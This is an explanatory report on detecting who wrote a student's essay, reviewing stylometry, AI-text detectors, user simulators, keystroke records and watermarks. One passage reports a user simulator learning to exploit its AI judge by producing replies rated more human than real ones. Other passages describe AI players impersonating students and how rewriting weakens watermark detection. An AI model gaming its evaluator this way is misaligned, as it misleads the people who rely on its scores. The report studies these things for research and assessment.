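In the tutoring example, the known writing is chat and the questioned text is an essay. PAN, a series of competitions in authorship analysis, set this kind of problem in 2022 with essays, e-mails, text messages and business memos by 112 people. The results confirmed that features of personal style that stay the same across different kinds of writing are extremely hard to find. Ma and colleagues considered the PAN collection too small for modern neural methods, so they built a larger one around the news articles and tweets of 500 journalists at the New York Times, the Guardian and the Times of India.

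The table gives the accuracy of four methods at deciding whether two samples had the same author. Half of the pairs shared an author. Ma and colleagues trained the first two methods on the same kind of pair used in the test.

| Method | Two articles | Two sets of tweets | An article and tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and character sequences | 69.5% | 69.4% | 55.8% |
| LUAR | 73.7% | 72.9% | 67.8% |
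| Llama 3 70B, told which style features to check | 76.1% | 84.9% | 58.9% |
| SELMA | 85.8% | 66.1% | 78.5% |

The third method is closest to asking a chatbot. Llama 3, an open model from 2024, was the best of the four at comparing tweets with tweets but only a little better than guessing when one sample was an article. With a simpler prompt that only described the task, it scored 48.8% on the mixed pairs and recognized hardly any of the same-author pairs. A teacher relying on that version would conclude that almost every essay was by someone other than the student in the chat, even when the student had written it. Newer models may handle the change of register better.

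SELMA, which Ma and colleagues developed, did much better on the mixed pairs. It compares embeddings from a language model that can follow an instruction, such as to look for similar style. Its success may partly reflect subject matter, because the underlying model had learned to match texts by meaning, and nearly all the journalists wrote mainly about one topic, which they probably tweeted about too.

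Short texts offer little other evidence of authorship, so methods tend to treat a shared subject as a sign of a shared author. When Ma and colleagues used only tweets about global politics, Llama's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 65.9%. With articles, the same restriction lowered it only from 76.1% to 72.3%. The student's chat and essay are about the same history assignment, so a chatbot could match them because of their shared subject even if an older sibling wrote the essay.

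Punctuation can cause the opposite error, making one writer look like two. When comparing tweets, the program that counted words and characters relied heavily on "#", "@" and "!", which are rare in formal articles. A program like this could misjudge a student who uses exclamation marks in chat but not in essays.

### Earlier messages may be borrowed too

Verification assumes that the student wrote the earlier messages. If a model or a friend wrote some of them, the comparison can accept an essay the student didn't write or reject one they did. Suppose a student uses "I" 30 times per 1,000 words and a chatbot uses it 10 times. If the student wrote all of the earlier text, its rate is about 30, and an essay by the chatbot stands out. If the chatbot wrote half of that text, the rate is about 20, which is equally far from both. If the chatbot wrote three-quarters, the rate is about 15, which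 is closer to the chatbot's, so the student's own essay stands out instead.

A student who has used a model since the first message may also have a consistent style, so the absence of a sudden change is weak evidence that the student wrote everything. An AI-text detector might identify the model's writing if the messages are long enough, but it would not reveal that a friend wrote them all.

Innocent pasting also contaminates the sample. The robotics students that Brender and colleagues studied pasted most of the text in their prompts, so a style profile built from whole prompts would mostly describe the assignment sheet, error messages or code. Removing the pasted text would leave only about a dozen words per prompt. It also may not isolate the student's own writing, because a student can paste a paragraph they wrote in a word processor or retype someone else's from another screen.

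### Users may pick up the chatbot's style

People who talk to each other tend to adopt each other's wording, and users may do the same with a chatbot. If an AI tutor keeps mentioning a "thesis" and "counter-arguments", the student will probably start using those terms. After a few weeks, the student's own writing could look less like their first messages and more like AI text, which would make both authorship verification and AI-text detection less reliable.

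Such drift should be gradual, whereas a borrowed essay changes the style all at once. Telling them apart requires enough text to see a trend, and seven short messages are too little. Comparing the essay only with recent messages would allow for drift, but it would leave even less writing known to be the user's own.

Users can also move away from the chatbot's style. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) ran a chat game in which AI players impersonated middle-school students. One student reported avoiding slang after the AI players started using it, because the imitation was frightening. The students and their imitators wrote more alike on the second day than on the first, but the AI players were designed to copy the students, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the students.

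### AI-text detection on user messages

Some of the most direct evidence on chat messages comes from research on user simulators, language models that play the part of a user so developers can test chatbots without recruiting people. Developers then check whether the simulated messages pass as human.

Naous and colleagues trained two user simulators on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. For comparison, they prompted four ordinary assistant models to imitate users and included a simulator from earlier work. They then ran Pangram on 2,000 opening messages from each source. The table gives Pangram's average confidence that a human had written the messages.

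| Source of the messages | Average confidence in a human writer |
|---|---|
| Real users | 90.2% |
| Four assistant models, prompted to imitate users | 0.04–3.3% |
| Three models trained on real user messages | 77.7–80.2% |

An average confidence of about 90% is consistent with different false-positive rates. A school would have no false positives if Pangram rated every real message about 90% likely to be human-written, but a 10% false-positive rate if it rated nine in ten as certainly human-written and the tenth as certainly AI-generated. Some of the real messages may also have contained pasted AI text.

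Naous and colleagues conclude that AI-text detectors mainly detect the way assistants write. Their perplexity measurements fit this. They compared an assistant version of Llama 3 with a simulator, built from the same base model but trained on users' messages. On messages from real users whom neither model had seen in fine-tuning, the assistant had a perplexity of 26.2 and the simulator 5.6, which means the messages were much more predictable to the simulator. A perplexity threshold that works with an assistant model could therefore label many human messages as AI if the analyst switched to a simulator.

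This weakness matters most when a program poses as a person, for example to fill in surveys. A student who copies an answer from ChatGPT sends text in an assistant's style, which the detectors recognize if the answer is long enough.

### Can people recognize a simulated user?

Three studies in 2026 asked people which of two users was real and which was simulated. The table shows how often they chose the simulated user as the real one. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would do so 50% of the time.

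| Simulator | Type of conversation | Mistaken for the real user |
|---|---|---|
| General models, prompted | Customer service | Under 2% |
| TRACER, first training stage only | Customer service | 38.2% |
| TRACER, fully trained | Customer service | 50.5% |
| SWE-Together | Programming | 46% |
| Turing-RL, first training stage only | Chat | 49% |
| Turing-RL, fully trained | Chat | 57% |
| Turing-RL, fully trained | Reddit | 50% |

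*TRACER* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) showed judges two complete customer-service dialogues, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile. The general models playing customers were recognisable by their neat structure, lack of human mistakes, excessive cooperation and habit of putting too much information in each message. They also made unrealistic decisions. Real customers left their contact details in 51% of the test sessions, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 6% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in 80%. A whole conversation therefore provides evidence beyond the wording of any single message.

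*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also used a prompted simulator, so its result for programming looks surprising beside the failure of the general models. However, its simulator worked from an analysis of what a real user had asked for and when, and it had to write only the follow-up messages because each session opened with that user's actual request. Four annotators made 312 choices, and the 95% confidence interval for the simulator's score ran from 40.5% to 51.6%. The annotators could therefore have had anywhere from no ability to a modest ability to spot the simulator.

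The third study comes closest to authorship verification. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 360 people some of a user's earlier messages and two replies, one by the user and one by a simulator, and asked which the user had written. In chat, people chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time. In one published example, the real user had changed the subject while every simulator stayed on it. If judges expect continuity, they may reject a real reply because it changes the subject, but one example isn't enough to show that this explains the 57%.

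Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, comparing its choices with the majority vote of about six people for 50 users in each setting. Sonnet was at least as accurate as the majority vote in most conditions, but the people were often close to chance, so this is weak evidence that it judges well. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also found that their simulator was learning to exploit an AI judge by writing replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones, so they capped the reward to discourage this.

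All three studies made the task easier than it would be in a live chat, because the judges knew that exactly one of the two options was human. A tutoring chatbot gets one message with no alternative to compare it to, and most messages are probably genuine. On the other hand, the judges didn't know the users, and a teacher who has known a student for a year might do better.

### AI impostors in a children's game

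Schumacher and colleagues ran a game that gives some idea of how much familiarity helps. Small teams of students chatted with an equal number of AI players, each of which impersonated one of them, and then voted on who was an AI. The students' messages averaged fewer than nine characters, or about two words, but 79.3% of their votes on the first day were correct. On the second day, 86.7% were correct, even though the AI players had more information about each student by then. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

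The students increasingly relied on things the AI players couldn't know. One asked what colour the wall was, and another asked for a full last name. Messages of this kind rose from 3% to 15.4% of all messages between the two days. The answer to a well-chosen question can be strong evidence of who wrote it, even when it is only two words long and its wording gives little evidence.

Schumacher and colleagues then gave the transcripts to three language models and asked which players were human. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. F1 combines the share of humans a model identified with the share of its "human" answers that were correct. Always answering "human" would have scored 0.65. These scores can't be compared directly with the students' votes, which measure something else. The students also knew each other and could see the room.

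The missing context can't fully explain the result, because two researchers who read the full transcripts afterwards were about 92% accurate. They knew the game well, had no time limit and settled their disagreements together, but the transcripts evidently contained enough information for them to judge. All three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 27B) were small, so the result doesn't show what a leading model could do in late 2026.

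Some students also wrongly voted out classmates for using correct spelling, capital letters and grammar. One explained, "Kids don't use grammar when typing." The student in the tutoring example could face the same suspicion for a tidy essay.

### The student's essay

The 400-word essay is longer and more tidily formatted than the student's chat messages, and it has no spelling mistakes. In an ordinary chat turn, unusual length can be a sign of AI. When Dou and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to play the person being tutored in maths, its messages averaged 87.6 words, compared with 15.5 for real users. But the task changes how much people write. Real users getting help with a document averaged 32.6 words per message, about twice as many as in the maths sessions. If the assignment asks for 400 words, both an honest student and a chatbot will aim for that length.

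The formatting also has ordinary explanations. Schools teach students to state a thesis and answer counter-arguments, and the tutor may have recommended that structure a few messages earlier. The even paragraphs may come from a word processor or class template.

The missing errors show only that someone or something corrected the text. A spelling checker, a parent, or the student on a second reading could have done it. Writing in lower case with loose punctuation is normal in chat, where mistakes have no consequences, so it is weak evidence of how well the student can write for a grade.

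Much of the apparent evidence that an essay is borrowed comes from wrongly comparing it with the student's chat messages. If 95% of borrowed essays were long, tidy and free of errors, but only 1% of this student's chat messages were (invented figures), the likelihood ratio in favour of borrowing would seem to be 95. With a base rate of 10%, the odds would become 95 to 9, and the probability that the essay is borrowed would appear to be 91%.

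But the alternative to a borrowed essay is an essay the student wrote, not a chat message, so the student's chat messages have almost no bearing on the calculation. If 60% of the essays that such students write themselves are also long, tidy and free of errors, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. The odds are then 1.6 to 9, which is a probability of about 15%, only slightly above the base rate of 10%.

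Differences that the change of task can't explain deserve more weight, for example if the student confused two treaties in the chat but distinguished them expertly in the essay. Even then, the student may have looked them up in between, perhaps because the tutor had pointed out the mistake.

A sample of the student's earlier essays would help more than a longer chat, because it would show how the student writes essays. The new essay is also long enough for an AI-text detector. Neither approach depends on the contrast that made the message look suspicious.

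### Noticing without being asked

In all of these experiments, someone asked a person, a detector or a model to judge who had written a text. A tutoring chatbot normally receives a different request, such as "is this good enough to hand in?" None of the experiments measured whether a chatbot answering such a question would notice that the essay might not be the student's. This is the central gap in the evidence, because performance on a direct question about authorship doesn't predict how often a model would raise the question without being asked.

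Related work covers only parts of the problem. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models to identify, from a list, the model family that had written a response. The models did best with their own family. They were right 33.8% of the time about models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of the time about newer ones. In a separate experiment, some models adapted their maths explanations when told which model would read them, and the accuracy of weaker readers rose by up to 10%. So a model can use information about its partner when given it, and can sometimes work it out when asked, but neither result establishes that it does so unprompted.

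In the editing experiment by Panthi and colleagues, every model sometimes mixed a user's stray remark into pasted text. This gives some indirect reason to doubt that a model working on a task would notice a change of voice.

A direct test could use tutoring conversations in which half of the essays are borrowed and half are the students' own. Researchers would have the model continue each conversation and count how often it questioned the authorship of each kind of essay. They would then ask it about authorship directly in copies of the same conversations. If the model recognized borrowed essays when asked but rarely questioned them otherwise, it would have an ability that it seldom used.

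Even then, a tutor's silence would be hard to interpret, because the tutor may have noticed nothing or may have decided that the evidence was too weak to mention. The model's written reasoning might help distinguish the two, but only if it includes what the model noticed.

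## AI-polished prose and borrowed ideas

The student might truthfully say that they wrote the 400-word essay and then had ChatGPT tidy it up. Such requests are common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) notes that about two-thirds of the writing requests in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT asked it to modify the user's text rather than write something new. Disputes about authorship will therefore often concern text that is partly human and partly AI, for which "did an AI write this?" has no single right answer.

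Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In a heterogeneous text, each passage has one author, as when a student writes the first paragraph and a model writes the second. Someone who watched the student work could mark the boundary. In a homogeneous text, editing has entangled the two authors' work. If a model paraphrases the student's paragraph, every sentence makes the student's point in the model's words, so labelling each one "human" or "AI" would be arbitrary.

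### One paragraph with four kinds of help

Suppose the student's rough draft says: "The treaty made germany pay alot but it didnt make them weak. They still had there factories and in 1936 there army went back in the Rhineland and nobody stoped them." A chatbot could help in several ways (the examples are invented):

| Help | Result |
|---|---|
| Spelling fixed | The treaty made Germany pay a lot but it didn't make them weak. They still had their factories and in 1936 their army went back in the Rhineland and nobody stopped them. |
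| Sentences smoothed | The treaty made Germany pay a lot, but it didn't make the country weak. Germany still had its factories, and when its army went back into the Rhineland in 1936, nobody stopped it. |
| Rewritten | Although the treaty imposed heavy reparations, it left German industry intact. As a result, German troops re-entered the Rhineland in 1936 without meeting any resistance. |
| Written from one line ("the treaty punished Germany without weakening it") | The Treaty of Versailles punished Germany without truly weakening it. Its harsh terms bred lasting resentment while leaving the nation with the means to rebuild and challenge the postwar order. |

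The next table applies five definitions to these versions. The Pangram row is an estimate, not a test result. It is based on how The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the four categories in version 3.0 of the detector.

| Definition or rule | Spelling fixed | Smoothed | Rewritten | From one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI editing makes it AI prose | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Pangram 3.0's categories | Human or slightly AI-assisted | Slightly or moderately AI-assisted | Moderately AI-assisted or AI | AI |
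| No AI allowed | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| AI allowed for polishing only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it adds nothing | Violation |
| Who supplied the ideas? | Student | Student | Mostly the student | Mostly the AI |

The student wrote that Germany kept its factories and that nobody stopped its army. The rewritten version adds "as a result", which makes the factories the reason nobody stopped the army. This explanation is doubtful because France and Britain could have responded and chose not to. A teacher might mark the student down for a mistake the model introduced.

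### What editing does to style

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether AI-edited text looks like a weaker form of AI-generated text. They used about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Three open models made the edits, following 31 instructions, such as to fix the grammar or make a text more concise. Shan and colleagues then measured 14 features of style.

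The AI-generated texts had a fairly stable pattern across eight models and five kinds of writing. Their vocabulary was more varied than that of human texts, by about two standard deviations on average. Their entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses different words, was about one standard deviation higher. A simple classifier using the 14 features distinguished AI-generated from human text with 92% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 79% on text by GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI.

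Editing, by contrast, made the vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy, although one of the three models, GPT-OSS 120B, raised it. The largest change was a drop in the share of words that carry content, a feature that contributes little to recognizing AI-generated text.

The table compares the style classifier with EditLens, a neural detector that Thai and colleagues built to recognize editing. The figures are AUROCs.

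| Task | Style features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited or AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

So editing does leave traces, but mostly not in these 14 features. EditLens may have had an advantage, because Shan and colleagues took their editing instructions from its developers. Even so, it caught 91% of the edited texts only at a false-positive rate of 5%. At that rate, it would flag 45 of 900 students who had used no AI.

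### Where "AI-assisted" begins

EditLens estimates how much a model has changed a text. Its developers trained it in three steps:

1. They took human texts and had language models edit them, using a total of 303 instructions.
2. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One measure was the cosine distance between embeddings of the two versions. The other, called soft n-grams, was based on the share of phrases in the edited version that had a close match in meaning in the original.
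3. They trained a model to predict this distance from the edited version alone, since a teacher who receives an essay doesn't have the earlier draft.

The result is a score from 0 to 1, and the label depends on the cut-off. For the version trained on cosine distance, Thai and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.039 to separate human text from text with any AI involvement, and 0.960 to separate fully AI-generated text from everything else. An essay with a score of 0.3 would count as AI by the first cut-off but not by the second.

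No measurement can settle which cut-off is right. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in scientific writing, likewise says that the boundary depends on how much AI editing one is willing to accept. A single score also doesn't show how the editing is distributed. According to *MixDetect* (2026), two texts can have the same total amount of editing even if a model lightly changed all of one and heavily changed only part of the other. A teacher might accept light edits throughout an essay but object to a conclusion written by ChatGPT.

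Pangram, which adopted EditLens in version 3.0, divides long documents into windows and labels each one, so users need a second threshold to classify the whole document. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counted a book as having "substantial" AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25% of its windows as something other than human. The choice of window can also affect the labels. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a trial in which unchanged sentences switched category when the text around them changed. Pangram also rated a published article as 93% human although it included many passages openly credited to ChatGPT. These are isolated trials and don't give an error rate.

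### Rules that allow only polishing

Many scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to correct or paraphrase a review but not to supply its content. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models produce versions with different amounts of human input. The table shows how often two detectors labeled a review "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", on the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

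| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper alone | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rule allows polishing, so Saha and colleagues count the 3.1% and 3.4% as false accusations. If every reviewer at a conference with 75,000 reviews polished with AI, a 3% rate would mean 2,250 false accusations. The rate also depends on the model used. Pangram labeled 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", compared with 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. Even a few hundred false accusations would be a serious problem, so the argument against punishing reviewers on a detector's label alone is convincing. It is weaker as an argument against having the rule at all, since some reviewers will follow a rule that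 nobody can check.

Banning AI completely would make "mixed" labels count as violations too, but it wouldn't make enforcement easy. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "human", so it would miss most violations. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "human", but it also gave the "AI" label to 1% of the reviews with no AI involvement.

Reviewers can also break a polishing-only rule by accident. Models were more likely to add new points when the reviewer attached the paper, set a word limit longer than the draft, or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20% of reviews polished in these ways as "AI". The same could happen to a student who pastes in the assignment and a 400-word limit along with a 250-word draft.

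How "mixed" results are counted makes a large difference here too. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) ran Pangram 4 in October 2026 on 15,118 of the polished reviews and counted AI-assisted text as half AI. By that rule, Pangram flagged 58.7% of them, compared with the roughly 3% that Saha and colleagues reported for version 3.0 when only the "AI" label counted. Changing the score threshold may matter much less. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of AI-refined abstracts it flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8%.

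### Judging the ideas without the wording

In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the piece on the grounds that the argument was Druckenmiller's own, which a detector that analyses prose can't verify.

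Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to judge where a text's ideas came from, whoever chose the words. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the text into an outline. Each item has a role, such as "evidence" or "rebuttal", and a short description of what the author says there. Druckenmiller's piece became 17 items.
2. For training, another model paraphrases the outline to remove the author's wording.
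3. IdeaLens learns from about 842,000 such outlines to predict whether Pangram had labelled the original document human or AI. The developers used only documents with one clear label and assumed that their words and ideas had the same source.
4. The developers set the threshold so that IdeaLens would flag 1% of a separate set of human documents.
5. Given a new text, IdeaLens reads only the outline and estimates the probability that the ideas came from an AI.

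Across 19 evaluations of fully human and fully AI texts, IdeaLens detected 91.1% of the AI texts with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. IdeaLens flagged 5.3% of the texts in which a model had written up or reworded a person's ideas, whereas Pangram 4 flagged 56.2%. The gap was wider for student essays with minor AI corrections, at 0.5% against 54.6%.

In another experiment, Rajendhran and colleagues took 237 human documents and had models write new versions from increasingly detailed descriptions of them.

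| What the model received | Flagged by IdeaLens | Flagged by Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and type of document | 94.9% | 100% |
| Also genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 100% |
| Also the central theme | 86.1% | 100% |
| Also the order of the parts | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| The theme and a full outline | 23.6% | 98.3% |
| A full outline, with orders to add nothing | 6.8% | 92.4% |

The student's one-line idea about the treaty resembles the row with the central theme, so IdeaLens would probably flag an essay written from it, even though the thesis was the student's. When the original documents were AI-generated, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level, so a detailed plan made a text look human only if a person had written the plan.

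### People writing out a model's ideas

The reverse case is a student who gets an argument from a chatbot and writes it up without help. Rajendhran and colleagues created TwiceTold to test this case. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories, and 17 computer science students and faculty wrote their own versions from outlines, without seeing the model's text. The participants wrote in person, which made secret AI use less likely.

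IdeaLens flagged 48 of the 50 originals and 34 of the 50 human-written versions (68%). With only 50 stories, the 95% confidence interval for that 68% runs from 54% to 79%. Pangram 4 rightly flagged few of the human versions (four), since people had written the prose.

The 16 stories that IdeaLens missed usually followed the outline but added events or details about the setting. On average, about a fifth of the items in an outline of the writer's version were not in the original outline, so the ideas weren't purely the model's. Some of the evidence was superficial because the outlines included names that models overuse, such as "Mara". Replacing the names of people and places lowered IdeaLens's average AI probability from 79.8% to 69.4%.

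These 50 stories are nearly all the evidence on AI ideas in human prose. They are the only such cases among the 36,427 documents that Desai and colleagues used to test chatbots, but they determine a quarter of each model's average score because the four combinations count equally. On these stories, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 30%. None of the stories is an essay, and no writer was trying to pass off an argument as their own.

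IdeaLens has other weaknesses that matter for the student's essay. It detected only 51% to 79% of stories from four newer models, compared with 97% of those from older ones. Its outlines also vary from run to run. When Rajendhran and colleagues outlined each document five times, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents but for only 52.5% of those near the threshold.

### Can a text reveal where its ideas came from?

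IdeaLens recognizes ideas that are typical of AI. It gives higher AI scores to details that would fit any similar subject, numbers without the context needed to check them, and claims that go beyond their evidence. It rates ideas as more human when they come with sources a reader could look up or acknowledge unsolved problems. A student who hasn't read much could easily write an essay with all the traits that raise the AI score.

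This doesn't seem to cause many false positives. IdeaLens flagged only 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, though many of those essays presumably contained common ideas. But if one student takes the argument about the treaty from a textbook and another gets it from Claude, their essays could have the same outline. IdeaLens would then have to classify both essays the same way, as would any other detector that used only the outline.

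Ideas that a student discusses with a chatbot and then rethinks are even harder to attribute, because a choice between "human" and "AI" doesn't fit them. A chat log can help. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) compared people's final texts with what a model had suggested, and credited a phrase to the AI only if it wasn't already in the user's prompt. Without that check, a student's point would be credited to the AI if the chatbot repeated it. The study also compared passages by meaning to catch paraphrases. Neither method can record what someone worked out away from the chat.

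IdeaLens also can't detect ideas borrowed from another person, because it would correctly label an older sibling's or a historian's argument "human".

IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's piece a 98.3% probability of AI ideas, above its threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues say this isn't direct evidence of how Druckenmiller wrote it. Even if IdeaLens is right, the piece could express Druckenmiller's sincere opinion, since people often adopt arguments they first heard elsewhere. Chat logs or drafts might have shown how much of the argument came from AI, but Gigot didn't provide any.

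## Typing records, watermarks and questions about the work

The drafts and chat logs missing from Druckenmiller's case are provenance evidence, which shows how a text was produced. For the student's essay, such evidence could come from the program the student typed in or from the company whose model may have written it. The tutoring chatbot usually has access to neither, but it can ask the student about the essay.

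### Pastes and draft histories

Writing software can log when a document changes and by how many characters. Typing raises the character count gradually, while a paste raises it all at once.

Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, tested whether typing records can show that a writer handed the whole task to an AI. They used 1,447 real sessions in which crowdworkers wrote stories and essays and could accept short suggestions from GPT-3. They found no public data on people pasting in whole AI texts, so they simulated 400 sessions in which one to three pastes supplied 90% to 98% of the document, followed by light editing. Their classifier recognized nearly all the simulated sessions and wrongly flagged one of the real ones (0.07%). A simpler rule flagged any session in which more than 511 characters arrived without a two-second pause. It caught 97% of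 the simulated sessions but also flagged 1.7% of the real ones.

Those false-positive rates apply to people who composed their text in the logged editor. Davalos and Zhang point out that drafting in another program, dictating, working offline or pasting in a teacher's template can produce the same kind of jump. Pasting the student's 400 words (roughly 2,400 characters) into the chat would also break the 511-character rule, so a record from the word processor where the student worked would be more useful.

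A draft history that shows paragraphs growing over three evenings, with sentences moved and one argument abandoned, is hard to reconcile with copying a finished essay from a chatbot. It is weaker evidence of who was typing, and the ideas could still have come from another window. Draft histories also miss help that arrives in small pieces. Writers in the real sessions kept 93% of the characters that GPT-3 had inserted, but the classifier had trouble distinguishing those sessions from ones with little or no AI help. Davalos and Zhang consider this desirable because permitted help shouldn't trigger a flag, but it is a serious gap for a school that bans all AI help.

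These records needn't contain the student's words. Davalos and Zhang's programming data came from snapshots up to 45 seconds apart, and they argue that simple counts of changes at that interval are enough. They also want students to know in advance what the software logs and to see the same timeline as the teacher. A full version history is more intrusive because it also preserves every sentence the student deleted.

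### Composing and copying out

Some exams disable pasting, so anyone using text they didn't write has to type it in. Keystroke timing can reveal the copying. People composing their own text pause to plan and go back to delete and insert words, while people copying type more steadily from beginning to end.

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures how closely the length of a typing pause follows the difficulty of the words after it. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, gives typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying. In an experiment that Davalos and Zhang cite, typing patterns distinguished composed essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy.

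Results from real exams and from students using ChatGPT are less impressive. *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained for the Duolingo English Test, a remote exam that gives people five minutes to type an answer. The data included 12,000 samples from sessions with confirmed cheating and 126,000 from sessions where reviewers found no violation. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports on recordings of 34 students who wrote their own answers and then copied out ChatGPT's. Another 90 people wrote their own answers and then paraphrased AI-generated ones.

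| Test | Own writing flagged | Borrowed writing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues, copying in real exams | 1% | 59% |
| Mehta and colleagues, copying from ChatGPT (two best models) | 12–14% | 4% |
| Mehta and colleagues, paraphrasing an AI (three models) | 17–27% | 16–18% |

The 1% in the first row is an average. Among test takers with clean records, the Duolingo detector flagged 2.8% in Eastern Asia, 1.5% in Southern Asia and 0.2% in Northern America. Niu and colleagues call the differences small, but the rate in Eastern Asia was about 12 times the rate in Northern America. Some of the gap could reflect copying that the reviewers missed.

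Error rates also depend on the training data. When Mehta and colleagues trained one of their two best models on two older collections, it missed 94.9% of the AI-assisted answers. When trained on a different combination, it flagged 35.5% of genuine writing. A school therefore can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own students and keyboards.

Typing records are least reliable for people who don't type in the usual way. Someone who dictates a first draft produces no keystrokes, and the text may arrive in blocks that look like pastes. Delays with eye-gaze and switch devices reflect the equipment more than the writer's thinking. Condrey warns that motor impairments, screen readers, touchscreens and writing in a second language can also distort the timings. He acknowledges that the method still needs testing across such groups. A strange or missing typing record is therefore no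 evidence against a student who uses these tools.

Recording keystroke timing also poses a high privacy risk, because the timing can identify people. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes an experiment with 3,110 pairs of essays by people who had taken an exam more than once and 3,110 pairs by different people. A classifier that compared typing patterns misjudged about 4.7% of each kind of pair when its threshold was set to make the two error rates equal. This method could expose a person who sits exams for others, even if that person composes the answers and a test for copying would therefore miss them. But whoever holds the typing logs could also use them to recognize an honest student elsewhere.

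Individual typing habits are less dependable than that result suggests. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites work by Deane and Zhang in which few features stayed even moderately stable from one essay prompt to another. To protect privacy, Condrey proposes rounding the intervals between keystrokes to multiples of 5 milliseconds. This blurs the timing of the quick finger movements that identify a typist more than it blurs planning pauses of one to five seconds. Condrey's figures for the privacy gain are projections, not measurements.

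### How a watermark works

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the biased-token method, which hides a watermark in a model's choice of words. It has three steps:

1. Before the model chooses a token, a program uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
2. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often.
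3. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

Human writers don't know the lists, so they hit green tokens only by chance. A z-score, like those in Burrows's Delta, compares a text's count with that chance level:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text written by a person should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07.

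| Green tokens out of 200 | z-score | Flagged at z > 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | No |
| 115 | 2.12 | No |
| 128 | 3.96 | No |
| 129 | 4.10 | Yes |
| 140 | 5.66 | Yes |

With a threshold of 4, the formula predicts about 3 false positives per 100,000 human texts. If 900 honest students each submitted one essay, the expected number of false positives would be 0.03. The real rate can be higher, because the z-score relies on an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes an exact test that avoids this problem.

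Watermarks are harder to detect in short or rewritten texts. Suppose 65% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. If someone then replaces half of the tokens without knowing which tokens are green, about half of the replacements will be green by chance, and the overall share will fall to about 57.5%.

| Text | Tokens | z-score, unedited | z-score, half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-word chat message | 12 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
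| Short paragraph | 50 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Passage in the example above | 200 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Student's 400-word essay | 530 | 6.9 | 3.5 |

A substantial rewrite can weaken the signal further. Each list depends on the preceding text, so changing one word can also alter the lists for the words after it. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), detection requires a long enough passage that is still close to what the model produced.

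Predictable text is also hard to watermark, because the model has few word choices in which to leave a pattern. For example, "Mathematica" is the only correct next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

### Watermarks in 2026

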